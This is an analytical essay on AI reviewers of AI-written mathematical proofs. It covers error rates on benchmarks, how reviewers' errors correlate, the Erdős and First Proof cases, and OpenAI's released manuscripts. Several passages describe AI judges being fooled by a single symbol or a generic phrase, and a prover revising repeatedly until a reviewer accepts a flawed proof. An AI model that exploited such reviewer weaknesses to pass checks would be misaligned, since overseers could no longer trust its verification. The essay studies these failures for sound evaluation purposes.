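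A model can also write critiques without special training. The method in Nie, Ye and colleagues' *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits the review into two jobs. In the first, the model is prompted to look for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller parts of it. These include logical errors, such as missing cases, circular reasoning and answering the wrong question, and misused concepts, such as theorems applied without their hypotheses. For each suspected error, the model has to quote the text, explain why the step fails and say how this affects the conclusion. In the second job, the model is given one suspected error at a time and labels it unreal, minor or substantial. The method rejects the solution if enough runs of this second prompt label the same error substantial.

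The search prompt also includes an instruction not to report well-known standard theorems cited without proof, which avoids many pointless objections. But several of the Gemini proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined presented a false premise as a standard fact. A model that accepted such a premise would follow the instruction and not report it.

### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides the earlier baseline for AI reviewers. It contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. Thirteen judges marked each proof correct or incorrect, and accepted 43% of them. All the judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it.

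GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 90.8% of the test proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues call this on a par with human performance, because two judges who marked the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. But 90.4% is a rate of agreement, not of accuracy. If each judge is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904,$$

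which gives $p\approx 0.05$. A perfect reviewer would therefore score only about 95% against these labels. By the same reasoning, GPT-5's own error rate is also about 5%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the judges' mistakes. Most disagreements between judges arose because one of them had overlooked an error. If GPT-5 tends to overlook the same errors, it agrees with a wrong label and its true error rate is higher.

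A program that does no mathematical reasoning can also get part of the score. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marks a proof correct only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the text contains a row of three dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tended to separate sections with dashes. This makes a high score on this set less impressive, though it doesn't show that GPT-5 relied on such clues.

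In a harder test from the same study, GPT-5 judged 48 proofs by a weaker model of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It correctly rejected 41, for an accuracy of 85% (the paper misprints this as 87.2%), but the seven it accepted all had critical errors. Neither adding a reference solution to the prompt nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

### False acceptances and false rejections

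A single accuracy figure can hide what a reviewer most needs to know, so newer studies report the two kinds of error separately. For AdvancedMathBench, experts with doctoral-level training examined 888 AI-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. They read each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors from ones that a minor correction would fix. In the last column of the table, a rejection counts only if the model's reasons also agreed with the expert's analysis.

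| Reviewer | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rejected almost no sound proofs, but it accepted about six in ten flawed ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but also about one in five sound ones. For a quarter of the flawed proofs it rejected, its reasons didn't match the expert's. A reviewer who sees only the word "incorrect" can't tell whether the reason behind it was right, and an author who receives the wrong reason may change a step that was fine.

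Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the reasons with the experts' analyses. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time, so using a model for this comparison probably didn't distort the results much. The choice of proofs matters more. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model judge each proof several times and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. The error rates therefore apply to proofs that are hard to judge, and would probably be lower for a random selection. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

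The trained verifier runs eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs accept it. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on sound proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. On a separate set of proofs, it scored 82.1, well above GPT-5.5. It was trained and tested on the same kind of expert annotations, so this result doesn't show how well it would do on research papers.

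Some false rejections come from the conceptual check. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) compares a Gemini model's verdicts with human ones and finds that Gemini was sometimes too strict. If a proof used an advanced, unfamiliar theorem, Gemini could call the proof incomplete even when the theorem applied.

Expert labels contain mistakes too. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, the benchmark that took experts more than 500 hours to build. They found flaws in five of the 42 solutions labelled correct, and another expert confirmed this. One of the five contains the false claim that if a rectangle is divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner, then every cut runs right across the large rectangle. A simple counterexample is a square divided into a top half and two bottom quarters. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, where only the two quarters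 have a corner.

### Tests on research proofs

Nie and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on 94 solutions to the first twenty First Proof problems. People had judged 35 valid and 59 invalid. Since correct solutions to research problems are rare, the team limited how many valid solutions a reviewer could reject, then measured how many invalid ones it caught. With a limit of 5%, a reviewer could reject only one of the 35 valid solutions.

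| Method, at most 5% of valid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions rejected by gpt-oss-120b | Invalid solutions rejected by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 36% | 43% |
| Separate search for errors and check of each one | 58% | 60% |
| The same, with a trained checker | 62% | not tested |

Checking logical structure and the use of concepts separately helps considerably, but even the best version accepts 38% of the invalid solutions. The researchers used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve. They also chose the rejection threshold on the same solutions they were testing, which makes every method look better than it is. In a check on competition problems, they set the threshold beforehand using other solutions. Voting caught none of the 58 flawed solutions, while the new method caught 45 and wrongly rejected two of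 50 sound ones.

With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the team gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the preprints' main conclusions still held after the corrections. The team doesn't say how many false alarms the experts had to read.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares two AI reviewers on whole mathematics papers with errors that the authors later corrected. After eight runs, each reviewer had missed about 40% of the known errors. They also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some of these may have identified real mistakes that nobody had recorded.

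### What a second review adds

Suppose an AI reviewer checks 100 AI-written proofs, 30 of which are flawed. It passes 20% of the flawed proofs and 90% of the sound ones. It accepts 6 flawed proofs and 63 sound ones, so 6 of the 69 accepted proofs, or 8.7%, are flawed.

The share of accepted proofs that are flawed depends on how many were flawed to begin with. Suppose an AI reviewer accepts 20% of flawed proofs and 90% of sound ones. If 90 of 100 proofs were flawed, it would accept 18 flawed proofs and 9 sound ones, so two-thirds of the accepted proofs would be flawed. The reviewer would still save work, because an expert who read every accepted proof would read three for each sound one, instead of ten.

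Now return to the case with 30 flawed proofs, and send the 69 accepted ones to a second reviewer with the same error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, it passes 20% of the 6 flawed proofs and 90% of the 63 sound ones:

$$\frac{6\times0.2}{6\times0.2+63\times0.9}=\frac{1.2}{57.9}\approx 2.1\%.$$

If the second reviewer always repeats the first one's verdict, all 69 proofs pass again and 8.7% are still flawed.

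The truth probably lies in between. Suppose that 3 of the 30 flawed proofs depend on a false belief that both reviewers share, so both always accept them. To pass 6 in total, each reviewer must also pass 3 of the other 27, or one in nine. Suppose that these other mistakes are independent.

| Second reviewer | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 63 | 8.7% |
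| Independent | 1.2 | 56.7 | 2.1% |
| Shares one false belief | 3.3 | 56.7 | 5.6% |
| Repeats the first verdict | 6 | 63 | 8.7% |

When reviewers share a false belief, adding more of them and requiring them all to agree eventually makes the result worse. The 3 flawed proofs that depend on the belief always pass, while each new reviewer rejects another tenth of the remaining sound proofs. After ten reviews, only about 24 sound proofs are left, and 10.9% of the accepted proofs are flawed.

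When Nie and colleagues required all 16 votes to accept a First Proof solution, they rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions with both models. Kong and colleagues' verifier also requires unanimous votes, but its training on repaired proofs was meant to make it less likely to reject sound ones.

### Why AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Several results suggest that AI reviewers are far from independent. In the First Proof test, gpt-oss-120b caught 35.6% of invalid solutions with 16 votes and the same share with 64. Sun found that simpler methods repeatedly accepted the same flawed proofs, and concluded that chance variation between runs wasn't the cause.

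Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on AI judges, cites a finding that nine leading models together carry about two effective votes. One common way to calculate such a figure assumes that every pair of judges has the same correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ verdicts is then as reliable as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

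independent ones. Nine judges count as two if $\rho$ is about 0.44. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.3.

Models probably share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. That text often states a claim for the familiar setting, where it is true, and rarely mentions the exception. A model may therefore apply the two-dimensional fact about the $\Phi^4$ measure in a proof about three dimensions, and another model that makes the same mistake won't flag it. Taking more votes doesn't help, because every run repeats the mistake. This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these experiments traced a shared mistake to the training data.

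Models can also share a tendency to be swayed by superficial features. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which a single symbol or a generic opening phrase led AI judges to accept wrong answers. This happened 81% of the time on average with Llama-3-70B and 6% with OpenAI's o1. Both models are old, but the large difference between them is a reason to test a reviewer on a few proofs with known faults before relying on it.

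Having a model review its own proofs is especially risky. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) notes that, in the Open Proof Corpus, models were significantly worse at finding errors in proofs they had written themselves. Partly for this reason, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) used problems with known final answers for its benchmark.

The risk of accepting a flawed proof grows if the model can revise its proof until the reviewer accepts it. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, use one copy of GPT-5 to write a proof and another to review it. The reviewer points out a fault, the writer revises the proof, and they repeat this until the reviewer accepts the proof or the rounds run out. Suppose that the writer can't find a correct proof, and that the reviewer accepts each flawed version with probability 20%,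 independently of the others. After five versions, the chance that the reviewer has accepted one is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%.

Le Duc and Liberti therefore add a Lean proof and have a person check the formal statement. Their abstract reports that the system settled almost a third of 66 open conjectures. A notice at the top of the paper says that the human checks are taking longer than expected and that, for now, readers should not take any of the proofs as correct.

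A second review is more useful if it does something different from the first. The reviewer can give the model the exact text of a cited theorem and ask it to check the hypotheses against the proof, or ask for a counterexample or a numerical test of one step. Nie and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b scored 0.90 when judging one suspected error and 0.68 when judging a whole solution, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But GPT-6 Astra decided which of the suspected errors were real, so the higher score partly measures agreement between two models.

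An AI reviewer can also help a human reviewer without giving a verdict. Dekoninck and colleagues had the model o4-mini list possible problems in each proof and told it not to say whether the proof was correct. The human judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. With the lists, they agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts about as often as before, so the lists don't seem to have swayed them.

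### The audits of the Kac's walk proof

*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (Liu, 2026) describes a proof that several AI systems audited. Kac's walk starts from any rotation of $n$-dimensional space. At each step, it picks two of the $n$ coordinate axes at random and rotates the plane they span by a random angle. The question is how many steps it takes until the result is close to a uniformly random rotation. Earlier in 2026, Pillai and Smith proved an upper bound of order $n^2\log n$. Liu claims to remove the logarithm.

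It is easy to check that the walk needs at least $N=n(n-1)/2$ steps to get close to uniform. Describing a rotation of $n$-dimensional space takes $N$ numbers, and each step contributes only one random angle, so the possible results of fewer than $N$ steps fill a set of zero volume among all rotations. Nearly the whole paper is spent proving the other half of the claim, that a constant multiple of $N$ steps is enough.

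Liu, a statistician at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, developed the proof in about three days with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Repairs and audits took another day. Some agents worked on separate parts of the problem while others looked for faults, including counterexamples to proposed lemmas. Liu dropped several claims that turned out to be too strong. When a step reduced to finite algebra, the system repeated the calculation exactly. A collaborator later ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5, a model from a different company.

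Liu treated agreement among the AI systems as "evidence for further checking, not as a proof by itself". He reviewed the theorem statement, the cited sources, the overall structure and the main reductions himself. The paper also includes a table listing what each stage of the proof depends on. A human has therefore checked most of the structure, but nobody has yet rederived all the long technical arguments line by line. Liu calls the paper a preliminary proof report and asks readers to report errors.

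Repeated AI review can still miss mistakes in a proof. Nie and colleagues report that a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years, went through twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. A separate search for errors later found a mistake that both the AI reviews and the human readers had missed. The authors corrected the paper and recorded the mistake in its Appendix A.3.

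## What reviews of recent AI-written proofs have found

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete published count of right and wrong answers. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system whose First Proof answers Sun later tested, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia's own AI reviewer passed 212 of the answers, which mathematicians then judged.

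| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct, for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that the mathematicians could grade, 68.5% were flawed. Even a good AI reviewer would pass more flawed answers than sound ones if Aletheia solved few of the 700 problems, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer was poor. Nobody graded the 488 answers the reviewer rejected, so the study can't show how many of them were sound.

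The human verdicts vary in quality too. Most of the first readers weren't specialists in the relevant field, and the team accepted noisier judgments to narrow the pool quickly. Specialists then examined the 27 remaining candidates. Feng and colleagues don't sort the 137 flawed answers by type of fault, so readers can't tell from the count which layer of checking caught them.

### Correct answers to the wrong problem

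The 50 answers to unintended problems are more informative. They make up about four in five of the correct answers, and many were trivial. Most of the misunderstandings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. One example is *convolution*, a way of combining two functions $f$ and $g$ on the positive integers. Additive convolution sums $f(a)g(b)$ over all pairs with $a+b=n$, and Dirichlet convolution does so over all pairs with $ab=n$. If both functions always equal 1, then at $n=7$ the additive version gives 6 and the Dirichlet version gives 2. A theorem about one kind of convolution can be false or trivial for the other.

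Bloom's site sets out its conventions, but the team didn't give them to Aletheia, so part of the fault lies in how the team posed the questions. A reviewer who compares the statement with the question word for word would find no mismatch. This comparison is part of the structural check, but in these cases it works only if the reviewer also looks up the field's conventions, which is part of the conceptual check.

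In other cases the site or Erdős had left something out, which made the problem too easy. The error in Problem 75 was the hardest of these to catch. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem, and the site had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned that Erdős's wording was flawed only when it consulted outside experts. A Lean proof would not have exposed the error, because Lean would have accepted a proof of the flawed statement.

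Of the 13 successes, Aletheia found five in the literature. It apparently worked out three more for itself, but others had already published solutions to those problems. The remaining five seemed new, two of them complete solutions and three partial. The team had at one stage counted nine new solutions, and the number fell because of earlier publications, not mathematical mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature took more work than checking correctness, and they judge that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

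Aletheia and its competitors have improved since December 2025, so the share of flawed answers is weak evidence about current systems. Misreading problems may be a more lasting difficulty, because a better prover can still solve the wrong problem. The full count is also valuable because such counts are rare. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a community wiki on the Erdős problems as an observational register of mixed activity. Such a register records what people report, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

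### The First Proof answer that OpenAI reassessed

OpenAI posted answers to all ten of First Proof's February questions on 14 February, just after the mathematicians had released their own. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, says the company at first thought its answer to Question 2 was likely correct. After reading the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, OpenAI decided the answer was wrong. It still thought its answers to Questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct.

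Scientific American reported that experts began to question several other credible-looking solutions almost as soon as First Proof decrypted its answers.

OpenAI doesn't say which step of its answer fails, so the fault can't be classified as structural or conceptual. Other systems' attempts at Question 2 contained both kinds of fault. Some let the function $W$ depend on $\pi$, a structural fault, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro relied on a "standard" result that requires something impossible, a conceptual fault.

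The way OpenAI prepared its answers may explain some of its early confidence. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some questions they picked the best of several attempts. They also had the model and ChatGPT exchange messages to verify the proofs and improve their style. Picking the most convincing attempt favours correct proofs, but also flawed proofs whose mistakes the picker can't see. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

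Knowledge of the field probably mattered as well. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says that Questions 4 and 6 came from fields familiar to many of his colleagues, and both answers stayed on the company's list. He doesn't say this of Question 2, which belongs to the representation theory of $p$-adic groups. One case can't establish a pattern, but readers may well misjudge proofs more often outside their own field.

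### Eighteen reports on ten results

A larger review project examined the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. According to OpenAI, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, generating text that would have cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean.

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 23 documents from the project. Eighteen are reports on individual chapters, and the other five set out methods and ethical rules. There are three reports on Chapter 5, one each on Chapters 4, 6 and 9, and two on each of the others. Sienicki and Sienicki assessed what these reports establish and didn't re-prove the ten results. Their main finding is that no confirmed substantive error in a principal result remains in the reports.

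To state such findings precisely, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four outcomes of a review: a *confirmed mathematical error*, an *unresolved proof gap*, an *expository omission* (a missing derivation that readers can recover), and *verification incomplete* (the reviewer didn't check deeply enough to judge the step). To confirm an error, a reviewer has to show that a statement is false, an inference is invalid or a hypothesis is violated, or give a reproducible counterexample.

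Errors, gaps and omissions are faults in the text, whereas "verification incomplete" describes how far the reviewer got. If a report allows only "correct" or "incorrect", reviewers have to record an unfinished check as one or the other.

Several chapters received favourable reports that also listed work for someone else to do. The last column of the table groups that work by the layers used here, although the reports don't group it this way.

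| Chapter | What still deserves checking | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| 2, on codes and packings | The use of representation theory and of compactness arguments | Mostly conceptual |
| 3, on a non-sofic group | The conventions of imported results | Conceptual |
| 3, on a non-sofic group | The order in which nested parameters depend on each other | Structural |
| 7, on lattice problems | Abbreviated calculations of thresholds and degrees | Reconstruction |
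| 10, on combinatorics | An optimisation described only as "direct" | Reconstruction |

The three reports on Chapter 5 agree that the mathematics is very probably right, but they object to how the chapter describes its originality. Its general tools already existed, and the new part is a construction that makes them work for one problem. Others complained more forcefully about credit. Scientific American ran the headline *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, although nobody in the dispute had found a mistake in the proof.

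The clean record is reassuring only to the extent that these reviewers would have found errors if there were any. The project offers no way to estimate how many they would have found, since nobody planted known errors in the chapters or compared the reports with a trusted verdict. The 18 documents also don't represent 18 independent reviewers.

### A withdrawn objection

The only apparent error in a principal argument was the Chapter 6 inequality that had lost a bar when software extracted the text from the PDF. The chapter is about *parallel repetition*, in which players play $n$ copies of a game at once and have to win them all. Here $W_i$ is the event that they win game $i$, and $W_D$ is the event that they win every game in a set $D$. Their chance of losing game $i$, given that they win every game in $D$, is $q_i=\mathbb{P}(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D)$. The manuscript's condition is that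 the average of $q_i$ over the games outside $D$ is more than $\delta$.

A condition like this is useful because at least one remaining game must then have a chance of loss above $\delta$. Adding that game to $D$ gives

$$\mathbb{P}(W_{D\cup\{i\}})=\mathbb{P}(W_D)(1-q_i)<(1-\delta)\,\mathbb{P}(W_D).$$

If $\delta=0.1$ and the condition keeps holding, ten such additions bring the chance of winning all the chosen games below $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

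Without the bar, the condition concerns the average chance of *winning*. It then holds even if the players are certain to win every remaining game, in which case adding games to $D$ doesn't lower the probability. Someone could therefore have backed the objection with a counterexample to the altered formula. The revised public audit withdraws the objection and records no confirmed defect in the argument it examined.

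The same risk applies when a reviewer pastes a PDF into an AI system, which may work from damaged text without anyone noticing. The reviewer should check the original page before reporting a fault that depends on a sign, a bar or an index.

### The dispute over Chapter 8

Chapter 8 claims to prove *Ehrhart's volume conjecture*. Take a convex body in $n$-dimensional space whose centre of mass is the origin, and suppose that its interior contains no other point with whole-number coordinates. According to the conjecture, the volume of the body is at most

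$$\frac{(n+1)^n}{n!}.$$

In the plane the limit is 4.5, and the triangle with corners $(-1,-1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$ reaches it.

Neither of the two reports on this chapter confirms an error. One recommends minor revision. The other recommends major revision because its reviewer found several passages too compressed to check. Some of these passages need approximations that hold *uniformly*, with one error bound that covers all cases. The false proof about limits failed because it lacked such a bound, so the reviewer's question about these passages is structural and concerns the order of quantifiers. Other passages apply theorems about positivity without clearly showing that the theorems' hypotheses hold, which raises a conceptual question. The remaining doubts concern how the argument passes to a limit.

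Sienicki and Sienicki consider the verification incomplete and refuse to average the two recommendations into something like "moderate revision". This seems right, because the reports measure different things. A reviewer who can fill in the compressed passages may reasonably ask for small changes, but one who can't has no basis for accepting the proof.

The inequality is true if the formal statement in OpenAI's Lean proof expresses the conjecture correctly. The open question is then whether the written chapter proves it.

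### The auditors' own part in the project

Sienicki and Sienicki organised the broader project and contributed to the reviews, so they are not outside observers. Their contributions include the audit of Chapter 6, which contains the mistaken objection. The collection has only one report on that chapter, so the favourable verdict on it apparently rests on their own work. Krzysztof Sienicki also gives his affiliation as Naturally Intelligent Systems, which published the form for assessing the chapters. The form appeared on 15 August, so earlier reports may not follow it.

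The two authors disclose all this, along with their use of generative AI to organise, write and check the article. They have put the underlying reports online, but the collection doesn't always show whether an AI system helped with a report, and in those cases they leave the question open. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the record comes from people working through the mathematics and how much from AI analysis that a person approved.

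The audit is most trustworthy where its findings go against its authors' interests, as with the withdrawn objection. Its overall verdict calls for more caution because the people who ran the project also judged what it achieved.

### Evidence from later research

A proof can also gain support when other mathematicians use it. How much depends on which part they use, and this varies among the follow-ups to the August results.

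Chapter 3 constructs a group that isn't *sofic*, which means roughly that permutations of finite sets can't approximate it arbitrarily well. Francesco Fournier-Facio then used the same technical criterion to find a different source of such groups, and Kun and Thom examined the mechanism and used it to build further examples. People who reuse a method this way have to understand it well, and they have a strong incentive to notice if it doesn't work. But neither paper checks OpenAI's chapter line by line, and an error in the shared criterion would affect the new results too.

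Chapter 7 has a different kind of support, a stronger theorem that Song later claimed. One problem the chapter covers is the *closest vector problem*, which asks for the point of a regular grid in $n$-dimensional space nearest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem is that, under an assumption from complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always find a grid point whose distance from the target is within a factor $n^{1/400}$ of the smallest possible. Song claimed the same for the factor $n^{1/8-\epsilon}$, for any small positive $\epsilon$. In a million dimensions, OpenAI's factor is about 1.035 and Song's can be almost 5.6. Any algorithm that always came within a factor of 1.035 would also come within a factor of 5.6, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's.

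Sienicki and Sienicki call this the strongest direct support for any of the ten conclusions, provided the two theorems define the problem the same way and make the same assumptions. Song's proof must also not rely on OpenAI's theorem, because a mistake in OpenAI's proof could then invalidate both. Song's paper is a preprint, so it needs checking too.

Other follow-ups support less than they seem to. Zhou's pair of groups confirms that Connes's rigidity conjecture is false but not that OpenAI's infinite family exists. A later preprint by J. Liu on Ehrhart's conjecture determines which bodies reach the maximum volume. It doesn't settle the doubts about Chapter 8, because proving that no body exceeds that maximum is a separate task.

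Zhou and J. Liu both disclose help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Their work is independent of OpenAI's project, but it used an OpenAI model, which could repeat a false claim from the original proof. The reference site MathWorld also lists the August results, but a listing shows only that an editor considered them worth including.

### The 722 manuscripts of October

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger than the August collection, and OpenAI had checked less of it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as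 raw research data and warns that results without a formalisation may contain errors.

The first corrections came within a day of release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

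Finding a wrong sign takes reconstruction, because the reviewer has to redo the calculation. Neither a list of assumptions nor the exact wording of a cited theorem would reveal it, but the dependency graph shows which other results the error could affect. A reviewer who took the construction on trust could check every line of either dependent paper, find nothing wrong, and still approve a false proof. A dependency graph therefore has to include other manuscripts in the same release, and the reviewer should treat them as unproved until someone has checked them.

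OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Retraction Watch quotes the company's description of the changes, which include repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and a fix to one outdated citation. Dependencies belong to the structural check, and hypotheses and citations to the conceptual one. In that description, OpenAI doesn't say how many manuscripts had each fault, so it is unclear which check caught more.

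It isn't clear who found the mistakes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributes the corrections to an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. If the audit found that error, OpenAI published the manuscripts before finishing its own checks.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection. That figure covers only problems noticed by 8 October, when few people had read more than a handful of the papers, so it is not an error rate. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up. Infobae still reported three withdrawals on 29 November, but it took that number from early October reports, so there may have been more since. OpenAI records corrections as new versions in its public repository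 and keeps the old ones, so readers can look there for a current count.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the results it considered significant and withheld the prompts. Feng and colleagues counted every answer their AI reviewer passed, so readers can calculate how many flawed answers it let through. Readers can't make the same calculation from OpenAI's release.

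### Texts that reviewers couldn't read

Reviewers haven't got far enough into many of the October manuscripts to apply any layer of checking. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, according to Infobae, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University, in an article that appeared in Portuguese as Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems in the collection but couldn't understand the paper. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

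A reviewer who rejects an unreadable proof should report "verification incomplete", the only one of the four outcomes that fits, because the proof may still be correct. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one prominent result, and the output described the result as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence of an error, because AI reviewers often reject sound proofs, especially ones that use unfamiliar methods.

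Choosing which papers to read takes work. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. If he meant one of the 30, formalisation is much less common in his field than the overall figure of 42% suggests. Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have given reviewers a safer place to start, although they would still have had to check that the formal statements matched the text, which they did not in the Navier–Stokes proof.

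OpenAI handled a later result in the opposite way. On 26 October it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof spares other mathematicians from reading a draft that may be flawed, but nobody else can check its logical structure or its use of concepts until it is released.

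Mathematicians have begun to use some of the October results without waiting to learn whether the proofs are correct. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had removed technical difficulties from his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. He also said he didn't know whether anyone yet understood the proof. His use of the result is not the same kind of evidence as Fournier-Facio's, because he needs only the conclusion, while Fournier-Facio had to work with the method. If the proof turns out to be wrong, Kim will face the same difficulties again.

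## Whether an AI-written proof is harder to check than a person's

Some of the October manuscripts were hard to read, but even a clearly written AI proof may be harder to check than a person's. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (August 2025), Tanswell and Berg argued that nobody can be sure a model uses the same concepts as mathematicians do. They also argued that people are badly placed to check a model's proofs, so human checking doesn't remove this doubt.

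Both arguments concern *mathematical justification*, which Tanswell and Berg distinguish from having good evidence. Their example is the Miller–Rabin test, which uses randomly chosen numbers to check whether a large number is prime. A number that isn't prime passes one round with probability at most 1/4, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a trillion. A long traditional proof is far more likely to contain an error, yet mathematicians don't count a passed test as a proof. A proof must therefore offer something besides a low risk of error. One candidate is what the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls *transferability*, which means that an expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps. Someone who relies on the primality test also has to trust that the numbers were random.

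### The rule-following argument

The first argument adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from the writings of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Let $n$ be larger than any sum that anyone has ever worked out, and define "quus" by

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y&\text{if }x+y\le n,\\ 5&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every sum that people have done so far fits quus as well as it fits addition, so the record alone can't show which of the two they were using. Short lists of numbers have the same problem. The list 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 seems to continue with 16, but the formula

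$$2k+\frac{(k-1)(k-2)\cdots(k-7)}{5040}$$

gives the same seven numbers for $k=1,\dots,7$ and then 17.

Tanswell and Berg apply this to language models roughly as follows:

1. A model learns from a finite number of examples.
2. Any finite set of examples fits more than one general pattern.
3. The model may therefore have picked up a concept that agrees with the mathematicians' concept in every case so far and differs in the next one.
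4. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that such differences between them are rare and easy to correct. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in a model.
5. A model's record, however good, therefore gives only the kind of confidence that a primality test gives.

The argument requires only that the model's outputs could start to differ from what mathematicians mean, whether or not the model follows rules. In one of Tanswell and Berg's examples, a model gives $2+2=4$ everywhere except on line 1389 of a proof, where it gives 5.

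The fourth premise matters most. Without it, the argument would apply equally to human mathematicians, and Tanswell and Berg say they aren't trying to cast doubt on mathematics in general. They support the premise partly by pointing out that models have behaved strangely. Early models, for instance, could prove that $\sqrt2$ is irrational but often failed with $\sqrt3$. But they also say their argument would hold however reliable models became. If models stopped behaving strangely, the argument would depend on how differently people and models acquire their concepts. It is also unclear why long experience should count in favour of people but not of models. Tanswell and Berg could answer that shared biology explains why people will continue to behave as they have, which is reasonable but makes the difference between people and models one of degree.

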